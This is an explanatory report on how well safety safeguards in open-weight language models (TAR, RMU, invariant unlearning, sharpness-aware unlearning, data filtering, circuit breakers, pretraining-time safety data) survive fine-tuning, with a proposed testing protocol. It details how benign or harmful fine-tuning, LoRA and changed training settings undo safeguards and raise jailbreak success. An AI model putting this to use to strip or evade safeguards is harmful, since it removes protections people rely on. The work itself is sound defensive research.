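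The publisher of an open-weight model can't require firms that fine-tune it to use these methods. It can release training code and replay examples for them to use, and they could apply LwF or ProCon with only the published weights. But a firm has little reason to do either if it doesn't know that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken the safeguard. For RMU, publishing the replay set would also mean publishing text about the hazards the method is meant to suppress.

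## Can a safeguard be made durable before the model is released?

Developers of open-weight models can't control fine-tuning after release, so they have to build in protection beforehand. They can simulate later fine-tuning while training the safeguard, make the safeguard less sensitive to changes in the weights, or prevent the model from learning dangerous material in the first place.

### Rehearsing later training

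TAR, the method from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, starts with a model that already has a safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, that safeguard is random mapping, a representation-level fine-tune that moves activations on hazardous text toward random vectors, with one fixed vector for each token. TAR then runs one training loop inside another.

The inner loop copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as someone trying to recover the knowledge might. At intervals it measures a tamper-resistance loss, which is low if the copy is still safe. The outer loop takes the gradient of that loss at the copy's weights and uses it to update the original weights:

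θ ← θ − η × (λ_TR × average of ∇L_TR(θₖ) + λ_retain × ∇L_retain(θ))

Here θₖ is the copy after k steps. L_retain combines the usual next-token loss on ordinary text with a penalty for changing the activations on it. TAR then discards the copy and repeats the process, for 750 rounds in total.

An exact calculation would trace how each original weight affects every simulated training step, but that takes too much computation for a language model, so TAR ignores this effect. For example, if a weight starts at 2.0 and the simulated training moves it to 2.3, TAR calculates which direction 2.3 should move to make the copy safer, then moves the original 2.0 in that direction.

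How long the safeguard lasts depends heavily on the choice of loss. When TAR trained the model so that the copy would assign low probability to hazardous text, the safeguard held for only the first few simulated steps. Rewarding high entropy, meaning next-token probabilities spread evenly over the vocabulary, eventually made it hold for all 64 steps.

After many deliberate attempts to restore the knowledge, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 35.2% on the hazardous biology questions with TAR and 64.9% with RMU. But TAR also lowered the model's MMLU accuracy from 67.3% to 54.7%, as mentioned earlier. The average loss across the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity versions was 10.6 points.

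More than half of the MMLU accuracy lost in the biology version may be due to random mapping rather than the two loops. Random mapping alone lowered MMLU accuracy to 59.7%. The loops alone left it at 62.5% and gave almost the same resistance (35.5% on the biology questions after the attacks), although the model scored 47.3% on those questions before the attacks. With a gentler starting safeguard, TAR might lower MMLU accuracy much less.

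In the paper's one test of benign fine-tuning, two passes over economics texts raised the biology-safeguarded model's economics accuracy from 59.7% to 64.7%, but its hazardous biology accuracy only from 28.1% to 30.1%. This is encouraging, but the learning rate was 0.000002, a tenth of the default in Kim and colleagues' experiments, and the test had no undefended control or RMU model for comparison.

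TAR could also cause problems for some legitimate users. It trains the model to predict poorly after fine-tuning on hazardous text, and the paper warns that a customer whose data contains some of that text may get a model that performs badly. A vaccine company would be more likely to have this problem than a bank.

TAR protected refusals less well. After harmful fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% for ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 84.8% for the version with circuit breakers. TAR also lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.1 to 6.3.

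### Invariant unlearning

Rehearsal is slow because each outer update needs its own simulated fine-tune. Wang and colleagues developed invariant LLM unlearning (ILU) in response to RMU's rapid decay. ILU replaces the simulated fine-tune with a penalty computed at the current weights.

ILU adapts invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method from 2019 for training one model on data from several sources, called environments. Suppose two hospitals' X-ray machines print different marks on their images. A model that relies on the marks will need a different rule for each hospital. IRM splits the model into φ, which computes features, and w, which turns features into predictions. It looks for features that let one w work best everywhere:

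minimise Σᵢ ℓᵢ(w∘φ), where the same w minimises ℓᵢ(w∘φ) for every environment i

This is hard to solve because the best w changes whenever φ does. A common shortcut, IRMv1, treats the whole model as φ and makes w a single number that multiplies the model's output scores, so setting w to 1 leaves the model unchanged. If 1 is the best value for an environment, the slope of that environment's loss with respect to w is zero at w = 1, so IRMv1 penalises the square of that slope.

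Wang and colleagues treat a fine-tuning dataset as an environment and add the same penalty to the unlearning loss, which can be RMU's or NPO's:

L_unlearn(θ) + λ × Σᵢ (dℓᵢ/dw at w = 1)²

The penalty is weaker than the word "invariant" suggests. For example, if a model always gives two possible tokens scores of 2 and 0, it assigns them probabilities of 88% and 12%. If the first token is correct 88% of the time, the slope is zero, because making the model more or less confident wouldn't lower its loss. The gradient over the model's billions of weights could still be large, and later training would follow it. So the derivation doesn't prove that an ILU model will resist fine-tuning, and the case for the method depends on its results.

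Wang and colleagues applied ILU with RMU to Zephyr-7B, using GSM8K as the only environment, and then fine-tuned the model separately on six ordinary tasks. Average forget quality (1 minus accuracy on the hazardous biology questions) was 0.65, compared with 0.42 for RMU alone. The paper's "23%" improvement is in percentage points; the relative increase is 55%.

One of the six tasks was GSM8K itself, which could have inflated the average gain, but excluding it raises the gain slightly, to about 24 points. ILU also kept most of the original unlearning effect. Before the later training, the model's forget quality was 0.32 above the original model's. Afterwards, it was still 0.28 above on average, compared with only 0.05 for RMU alone. MMLU accuracy and performance on the six tasks hardly changed.

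Using three datasets in the penalty worked no better than using one (0.64). Using the hazardous text worked less well than using GSM8K, probably because the penalty then conflicted with the unlearning loss.

A second comparison used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and included TAR and latent adversarial training.

| Method | Forget quality before | Average over six tasks | MMLU before | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
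| Original | 0.28 | 0.29 | 62.4% | none |
| NPO | 0.73 | 0.61 | 56.8% | 15 minutes |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.72 | 0.64 | 57.8% | 21 minutes |
| TAR | 0.72 | 0.70 | 58.6% | 5.2 days |
| NPO with ILU | 0.73 | 0.70 | 57.7% | 2 hours |

ILU matched TAR in about a sixtieth of the time. TAR lowered MMLU by only about four points, perhaps because this version of TAR seems to use NPO's unlearning objective instead of random mapping. ILU added less to NPO than to RMU, because NPO alone was already fairly durable in this model.

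Wang and colleagues also compared the direction of the weight changes from later fine-tuning with that of the unlearning update. After plain NPO, fine-tuning partly reversed the unlearning update (cosine −0.41), while after NPO with ILU, it moved the weights almost at a right angle to that update (0.09). The penalty therefore seems to reduce interference, though the derivation doesn't fully explain how.

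None of the six tasks involved biology. In Che and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on harmless biology papers quickly undid other methods, so a biology company's data would be a harder test. Nobody appears to have tried ILU with circuit breakers, although ILU's penalty doesn't depend on the form of the safety loss.

### Flattening the loss around the safeguard

A more direct approach is to look for weights whose neighbours are also safe. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, adapted sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a technique originally meant to help models generalise. For unlearning, the objective is

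minimise over θ: [largest L_forget(θ + δ) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ] + λ × L_retain(θ)

Here δ is a change to the weights, and ρ limits its length. Finding the worst δ exactly would be slow, so SAM takes a single step of length ρ in the direction that raises the forget loss fastest. To a first approximation, this amounts to minimising

L_forget(θ) + ρ‖∇L_forget(θ)‖

When two sets of weights have equally low forget loss, SAM therefore pushes training toward the one where the loss rises more slowly in its steepest direction.

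ILU penalises the slope of an ordinary task's loss with respect to one artificial number, while SAM penalises the gradient of the forget loss with respect to all the weights. SAM therefore doesn't require developers to guess what customers will train on, but it accounts only for weight changes up to length ρ, and a long fine-tune can move the weights much further.

SAM withstood brief, deliberate retraining on the hazardous text better than ILU did. In Wang and colleagues' tests, forget quality fell from 0.68 to 0.36 with RMU alone, from 0.68 to 0.54 with ILU, and from 0.66 to 0.60 with SAM. They left SAM out of their main comparisons on ordinary tasks, so it is unclear which method a publisher should choose for benign fine-tuning. Fan and colleagues found that other ways of smoothing the loss also helped, including averaging the weights over the course of training. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*,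 published in 2026, applies SAM to models that process images as well as text.

Low curvature at the final weights isn't enough by itself to make refusals durable. In Guo and colleagues' models, refusals were still fragile after extra training had flattened the safety loss. Curvature measured at a single point can miss a steep rise in the loss a short distance away. SAM has some advantage because it computes the loss after taking a step, though only a short one.

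SAM would need changes before it could protect a circuit breaker. The rerouting loss has no gradient once an activation is 90 degrees or more from its original direction, so SAM would have no direction to test and would add no safety margin. A developer could instead train for a larger angle, such as 110 degrees, so that the activation would still be rerouted after drifting back slightly.

### Leaving the knowledge out

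If a model never learned the hazardous material, later training on unrelated text cannot bring it back. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested this by filtering the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. They first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect keywords, about 8% of the main training set. The stronger filter removed all of these documents. In the weaker version, a small classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the last stage of training, and those it judged harmless were kept. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

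The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of deliberate fine-tuning on text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as existing safeguards could withstand. A customer's ordinary data will rarely teach a model as much about the filtered subject, so this result is a useful upper bound on the danger from such data.

In a separate benign test, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on WikiText with the same training settings. This quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

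Filtering doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models could often find the answer in it. Models with circuit breakers still did badly, because circuit breakers disrupt the processing of hazardous text wherever it comes from. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model therefore made it less able to use hazardous information in the prompt, and the combination also resisted prompts containing worked examples better than filtering alone.

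That extra protection probably won't last as long as the filtering. No model withstood being fine-tuned and then asked questions with the abstract supplied. After a customer's harmless fine-tune, a model with both safeguards might still lack the hazardous knowledge but be able to use a document containing it that a search tool retrieves.

The main drawback is that filtering has to happen before the model is trained. In a later study using the same model design, training one model took about 20,000 GPU-hours and cost about $35,000, whereas adding a circuit breaker to an existing model took 20 minutes on one GPU. Training a leading commercial model would cost far more, but the developer has to pay most of that even without filtering.

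### Knowledge and dispositions

One objection is that filtering suits facts but not dispositions such as honesty or a willingness to refuse. Detailed knowledge of a pathogen comes from a small number of documents, which a developer can remove from the training data. But a model needs no specialised knowledge to lie or agree to a harmful request, and it can learn to do either from ordinary conversations and novels.

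O'Brien and colleagues accept this limit. They tested other researchers' models, whose training data had been cleared of toxic and generally harmful text, and found that these weren't consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered models. They suspect that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour in order to avoid it. Sam, Goyal and colleagues offer some support for this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). Among their 1.7-billion-parameter models, the one trained only on safe text was the least safe at the end of pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from general text.

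A synthetic experiment shows that safe text can also teach harmful abilities indirectly. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained 135-million-parameter models on descriptions of an invented world of drugs and their effects. A model was allowed to say that a drug causes heart failure, since a patient might need to know, but not to answer a request for a drug that causes heart failure. A model trained without any text that answered such requests still answered 43.2% of them after safety training and then harmless fine-tuning. It had learned the permitted facts and could use them in reverse.

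Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought that figure close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Filtering out knowledge as well as dispositions therefore risks making the model worse at answering legitimate questions. *Deep Ignorance* used a deliberately broad filter, and a narrower one might have left enough related biology for the model to infer what was missing.

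### Safety training during pretraining

For dispositions, the alternative is to add to the pretraining data. The methods tested so far set targets for text, not for internal representations, so they count as output-level training. They are still relevant to whether safety lasts longer if a model learns it earlier.

Li, Tang and colleagues had a classifier judge each passage of about 100 words and inserted its verdict, safe or unsafe, into the training text. The document ended after an unsafe verdict, which taught the model to stop generating there. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models this way and used the same format in later instruction training. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the model complied with essentially none of the harmful requests.

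That result depended on help from the company doing the fine-tuning. The company mixed about 30 of the original instruction examples into the customer's data and began each answer with a marker that prompts the model to give a verdict. Without these two measures, the model complied with 20.75% of requests. The publisher of an open-weight model can't require either. A version that learned to give verdicts only after pretraining also held up under harmless fine-tuning with the same help, so starting during pretraining made a clear difference only against harmful data.

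Sam and colleagues introduced safety data at the start of pretraining, after 20% or 60% of the 600 billion tokens, or never. The data consisted of harmful texts rewritten to explain the danger, examples of refusals and, in some runs, tags marking unsafe passages. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the models that first received this data at 20% were the safest with ordinary text generation. The models that received it from the start were the safest only with a search procedure that used the tags to discard risky continuations.

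They also trained simple classifiers on the models' activations to tell safe text from unsafe text. The classifiers did best on models that had received safety data from the start, but those models weren't the ones that stayed safest under ordinary generation. A clear internal distinction between safe and unsafe text evidently doesn't guarantee that safe behaviour will last. The models that received safety data earlier also saw more of it, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

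In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) address honesty and related dispositions more directly. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text that included about 1% invented documents about AI systems behaving well in difficult situations. They then asked the models to choose between two actions in scenarios involving deception, power-seeking and similar temptations. Adding the documents reduced the share of bad choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on topics the documents didn't cover. After identical instruction and safety training, and with a prompt asking for honest and harmless behaviour, models trained without the documents chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for models trained with them.

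Adding the documents only in midtraining, about the last tenth of a base model's training, produced most of the effect, so a developer doesn't have to train a model from scratch to get much of the benefit. Across the versions, average scores on seven general tests fell by two to four points.

The improvement also lasted through 728 million tokens of harmless fine-tuning on Python and multiple-choice questions. This test was long but probably easy, because the models without the added documents barely changed either, so the fine-tuning may not have put this kind of behaviour at risk. The data also came from collections that the models had already trained on, which makes the test resemble replay. When Tice and colleagues instead fine-tuned the models on subtly harmful advice, all of them became broadly misaligned, and the added documents gave no consistent protection. A more informative benign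 test would use unfamiliar data, such as a company's customer-service records, and settings known to weaken this kind of behaviour in an ordinary model.

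## How should durability be measured?

A safeguard can seem durable because the experimenter ran each fine-tune only once, or because the later training was too gentle to threaten it, as may have happened in the test of invented documents about AI systems. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-tested RepNoise and TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the tests could reverse the results.

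They used the weights each method's developers had released. Most of their runs used deliberately harmful data, so the damage they measured is at best an upper bound on what benign data would do. But the faults they found in the tests could just as easily distort a test that uses benign data.

### Small changes that reversed the result

In the original RepNoise test, the training examples came in a fixed order and the model always chose the most probable next token, so repeating the test gave the same result. Qi, Wei and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each fine-tune five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the RepNoise model about as harmful as Llama-2-7B-Chat without RepNoise. The published result was genuine, since it fell within the range of the five runs, but one run isn't enough to measure how often the safeguard fails.

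The TAR code was set to shuffle the data, but a software library could silently turn shuffling off or replace the experimenter's random seed, which determines the order. TAR's developers had reported that two of these harmful fine-tunes recovered no hazardous biology knowledge and a third raised accuracy from about 25% to 45%. Once the shuffling worked, all three exceeded 60% accuracy in at least one of five runs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about 71% before TAR.

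The training software mattered too. When Qi, Wei and colleagues switched to a widely used Hugging Face trainer and kept the main settings, RepNoise gave no protection and TAR failed more consistently. The switch also changed what the model was trained on, because the original RepNoise code had included padding, the filler that makes texts equal in length.

One fine-tune sometimes failed to restore the knowledge TAR had removed. With a different learning-rate schedule and no other change, it largely restored that knowledge every time. Under the original schedule, the first few updates were so large that the loss rose sharply, so TAR may have prevented recovery partly by making training unstable. A customer who chose a different schedule for ordinary reasons could unknowingly lose that protection.

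Even the format of the questions changed the result. An early release of the TAR model scored 24.0% on the biology questions in the standard format, but Qi, Wei and colleagues raised this to 39.8% by adding the special token that marks the start of a text. The model scored above 45% with Llama's chat format and answers taken from the whole reply. Much of the knowledge was therefore available before any fine-tuning. A revised release stayed near chance in every format, but it answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with gibberish.

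An average can also hide failures. TAR's headline figure is an average over 28 fine-tuning set-ups, 20 of which used the same dataset. Only two set-ups used LoRA, and those two largely broke the safeguard. Many ordinary customers use LoRA, so the average could be much worse if each set-up were weighted by how often customers use it.

Qi, Wei and colleagues also tested fine-tuning on harmless data. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 Alpaca examples, chosen with He and colleagues' activation-based ranking, largely restored its harmful answers. Fine-tuning the TAR model on text on which its safety training was meant to preserve performance largely restored its accuracy on hazardous biology. That accuracy had barely risen in the TAR developers' own benign test, which used economics texts. Qi, Wei and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher, which may explain much of the difference,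 though the data differed too.

A claim of durability therefore needs to state the conditions it covers. Qi, Wei and colleagues compare this to the ratings of burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A safeguard's rating could similarly cover LoRA fine-tuning on harmless data, within a stated range of learning rates and training lengths.

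### From forgetting to a retained advantage

Continual-learning researchers have standard ways to measure what a model loses. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, test a model on every task after each stage of training and calculate

backward transfer = average over earlier tasks of (final accuracy − accuracy just after learning the task)

Negative backward transfer means that later training made the model worse at earlier tasks. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) defines forgetting as the drop from the model's best earlier accuracy on a task to its current accuracy. If accuracy on the first task goes from 70% to 80%, then to 60% and finally to 50%, backward transfer is −20 points, but forgetting is 30 points because it is measured from the 80% peak.

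Both measures follow a single model. That isn't enough to judge an added safeguard, because harmless fine-tuning also weakens the refusals that the model had before anyone added it. One way to separate the two is to ask how much of the safeguard's lead over an undefended control remains:

retained advantage = (control's ASR after − safeguarded model's ASR after) / (control's ASR before − safeguarded model's ASR before)

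The formula is this report's own illustration, not an established metric. A value of 100% means the safeguarded model's lead over the control is unchanged, 0% means it is no better than the control, and a negative value means it is worse. By the same calculation, RMU kept about an eighth of its effect on forget quality after fine-tuning on GSM8K.

### A worked example

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, provide the figures needed for the calculation. They added safeguards to the instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. One safeguard was direct preference optimisation (DPO), an output-level training method. Another was flow steering, which uses a small separate network to move the activations at one layer away from values typical of unsafe answers and toward values typical of safe ones. This happens while the model runs and does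 not change its weights.

They then fine-tuned the DPO models and the undefended controls with LoRA on 20,000 examples from Alpaca-Cleaned. To test flow steering, they applied the original steering network, without retraining it, to the fine-tuned controls. Neither DPO nor flow steering is a representation-level fine-tune, so the example illustrates the measure but doesn't show how long circuit breakers last.

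The researchers used about 313 harmful requests with each of two jailbreaks: AIM, a role-play prompt, and refusal suppression, which discourages the usual wording of a refusal. The table shows averages over the three models, with leads in percentage points.

| Jailbreak and safeguard | ASR before | ASR after | Lead before | Lead after | Lead retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, control | 41.1% | 73.5% | | | |
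| AIM, DPO | 2.7% | 43.6% | 38.4 | 29.9 | 78% |
| AIM, flow steering | 30.8% | 60.2% | 10.3 | 13.3 | 129% |
| Refusal suppression, control | 28.8% | 39.4% | | | |
| Refusal suppression, DPO | 1.7% | 14.9% | 27.1 | 24.5 | 90% |
| Refusal suppression, flow steering | 19.8% | 35.8% | 9.0 | 3.6 | 40% |

Under AIM, the DPO models' attack success rate rose by 41 points to 43.6% after benign fine-tuning. That rise alone overstates how much of the safeguard was lost, because the control's rate rose by 32 points too, and DPO kept 78% of its lead. A company deciding whether to use the fine-tuned model should care more about the 43.6% attack success rate, because the retained lead measures whether the safeguard lasted, not whether the model is safe.

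Flow steering's 129% is misleading because it comes entirely from Llama. Steering at first lowered that model's rate under AIM by only 1.3 points, or about four requests, and after fine-tuning the lead was 29.4 points. In the two Qwen models combined, flow steering kept 35% of its lead and DPO kept 54%, which reverses their order in the table. A lead of four requests could be chance, and dividing by such a small number can produce almost any percentage. Researchers should therefore report both leads with the ratio, and omit the ratio when the first lead is within the test's random error.

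Averaged over the models, the raw rise in attack success and the retained advantage give the same ranking of the methods' durability under each jailbreak, but the rankings can differ for a single model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B under AIM, flow steering's attack success rate rose less than DPO's (12.8 points versus 39.7), but DPO retained more of its advantage (54% versus 38%). Flow steering's rate started at 65.2%, so it had much less room to rise.

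A high starting rate also limits the retained advantage. The control for that model already answered 83.3% of requests under AIM, so its rate had little room to rise, and nearly all of DPO's rise counted as lost advantage. A test with harder and easier jailbreaks would show whether this limit affected the result.

Safety before fine-tuning was a poor guide to safety afterwards. In Llama, the attack success rate under AIM was initially 7.7% with steering at layer 8 and 15.3% with steering at layer 16. After harmless fine-tuning, the rates were 71.2% and 9.9%. The fine-tuned control without steering had a rate of 39.3%, so the old steering at layer 8 had become worse than no steering. Guan, Chen and Pan used a single training seed for most of these comparisons, and another seed might give a different gap.

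They also tested a filter that can make up for lost safety without retraining the model. A probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, flags harmful replies, and the system replaces them with a refusal. In the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B model with DPO, this cut the average attack success rate across both jailbreaks from 50.0% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 12.4%.

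However, the probe read the activations of a separate 32-billion-parameter model that processed the finished conversation, so the fine-tuning couldn't damage it. The result doesn't show whether a probe attached to the fine-tuned model would keep working. Filters that read only the text also worked well when the researchers tried them on Qwen2.5-1.5B. A durability test should include results with all such filters switched off, since anyone who runs downloaded weights can leave them out.

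### A protocol for testing a safeguard

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a circuit breaker in Llama-3-8B-Instruct survives ordinary fine-tuning. The developer should start with three models: the circuit-broken one, ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the undefended control, and a version with extra refusal training on the same harmful requests. All three should get the same later data, in the same order, with settings chosen in advance. (TamperBench's separate searches for each model suit a worst-case estimate better.)

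With the undefended control, the developer can avoid blaming the circuit breaker for a general weakening of refusals, or crediting it with refusals that Llama already had. The refusal-trained model shows whether training that targets activations lasts longer than training that targets text. For unlearning, the developer would also need a model that never saw the removed material, to rule out that a higher score came from ordinary learning.

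The later training should include general instructions, mathematics, code and a company's own documents, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, so that the conclusion doesn't hold for only one kind of customer. At least one dataset should differ from the text the developer used to preserve ordinary behaviour while installing the safeguard (for circuit breakers, this text included UltraChat conversations). If the model has unlearned hazardous biology, one dataset should be harmless biology.

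Repeating the fine-tuning with several seeds guards against a lucky result, provided the developer checks that each new seed changes the order of the data. Five seeds would reveal large differences between runs but might not reveal a less common failure. If a safeguard fails in 20% of runs, there is a 33% chance that five runs will show no failure, and it takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%. With four datasets, two kinds of fine-tuning, five seeds and three starting models, the developer would need 120 runs. This is practical, since TamperBench used 80 harmless trials for each model, or 240 for three models.

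The set of harmful requests also has to be large enough that a few responses don't change the refusal rate much. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports two runs of the same defence with identical settings. After harmful fine-tuning, the model refused 20% of requests in one run and 40% in the other, a difference of two responses. With 300 requests, two responses would change the rate by less than one percentage point.

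Measuring durability on several sets of requests ensures that a result isn't a quirk of one benchmark. Guo and colleagues did this for refusal training, and found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples undid most of the safety gains on HEx-PHI, StrongREJECT and WildChat.

The developer should use the same judge throughout, because a change of judge can look like a change in safety. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), moving the score threshold for misalignment changed the rates but not the overall pattern before and after fine-tuning. The developer should also compare the judge with human labels. On 624 answers labelled by one of the researchers, Guan, Chen and Pan's judge matched the label 98.6% of the time, compared with 90.5% for an older set of instructions based on StrongREJECT.

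Testing at several points during fine-tuning, such as after 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 updates, prevents researchers from choosing a stopping point that flatters their results. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato recommend frequent tests for a similar reason, to produce a curve for each task. In their experiment on rotated handwritten digits, an ordinary network's backward transfer fell from −8 points with one pass through each task's data to −25 with two and −40 with five.

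The developer should also plot attack success against accuracy on the customer's task, because a safeguard might appear to last only by stopping the model from learning anything new. Chaudhry and colleagues call this failure to learn intransigence, and measure it by subtracting the model's accuracy on the new task from a reference model's. The undefended control can serve as the reference. If it reaches 40% on GSM8K and the circuit-broken model reaches only 25% after the same training, the test wasn't equally demanding for both models.

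Some runs should fine-tune the model on two or three datasets in sequence, with a full set of tests after each, because a second company's update may do more damage than the first's. Changing the order of the datasets shows whether the damage comes from a particular dataset or from the accumulated training. Comparing each score with the best earlier one, as Chaudhry and colleagues do, is useful because one round may strengthen refusals before the next weakens them.

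Requiring a minimum level of general ability, as TamperBench does by capping lost capability, prevents a broken model from being counted as safe. The developer should also apply this requirement before the later fine-tuning, and include tasks in which the model has to write out an answer. Qi, Wei and colleagues found that TAR caused a moderate loss on MMLU but a much larger one on grade-school mathematics, where the revised model scored 4.8%, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama, partly because it often wrote nonsense. MMLU did not detect this because it required only a choice among four letters.

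Good general performance doesn't show that a model is safe. In *SPQR*, image quality and how well images matched the prompt often held steady or improved after benign fine-tuning, even as the models started producing harmful images again.

A model that refuses nearly everything can appear to have a durable safeguard, so it is useful to measure refusals of harmless requests as well. This also helps explain why attacks succeed more often after harmless fine-tuning. Before that fine-tuning, Guan, Chen and Pan's Qwen2.5-1.5B model with DPO refused 69.2% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Afterwards it refused 32.4%, close to the control's 30.4%. Some of its apparent loss of safety may therefore have been a drop in its general tendency to refuse.

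The behavioural tests should include both plain requests and jailbreaks. After fine-tuning, the share of plain harmful requests that the Qwen2.5-14B model with DPO answered rose from 0.3% to 1.0%, but under the AIM jailbreak it rose from 6.7% to 86.9%. The tests should also cover harms that the safeguard doesn't target. TAR was meant to remove hazardous biology knowledge, yet the revised model answered 32.2% of the general harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, up from 22.2% before TAR.

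Internal measurements should be reported separately from these behavioural ones. For the circuit breaker, the developer would measure the angle between new and original activations on harmful text at layers 10 and 20. For RMU, the developer would measure the distance from the activation to its fixed target. If the circuit breaker's angle shrinks back toward zero while attack success stays low, ordinary refusals may be hiding the loss of the internal change. Reporting both kinds of measurement avoids treating safe answers as proof that the internal change survived, or its survival as proof that answers are still safe.

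Relearning speed rules out treating a disconnected safeguard as an erased one. The developer can turn the earlier comparison of retraining steps into a percentage:

saving = 1 − steps for the safeguarded model / steps for the control

In the earlier example of 30 and 150 steps, the saving is 80%. For unlearning, the developer would instead count the steps of harmless training before the removed knowledge returns. The developer can measure this without hazardous text by using invented facts, such as those about the fictional authors in TOFU.
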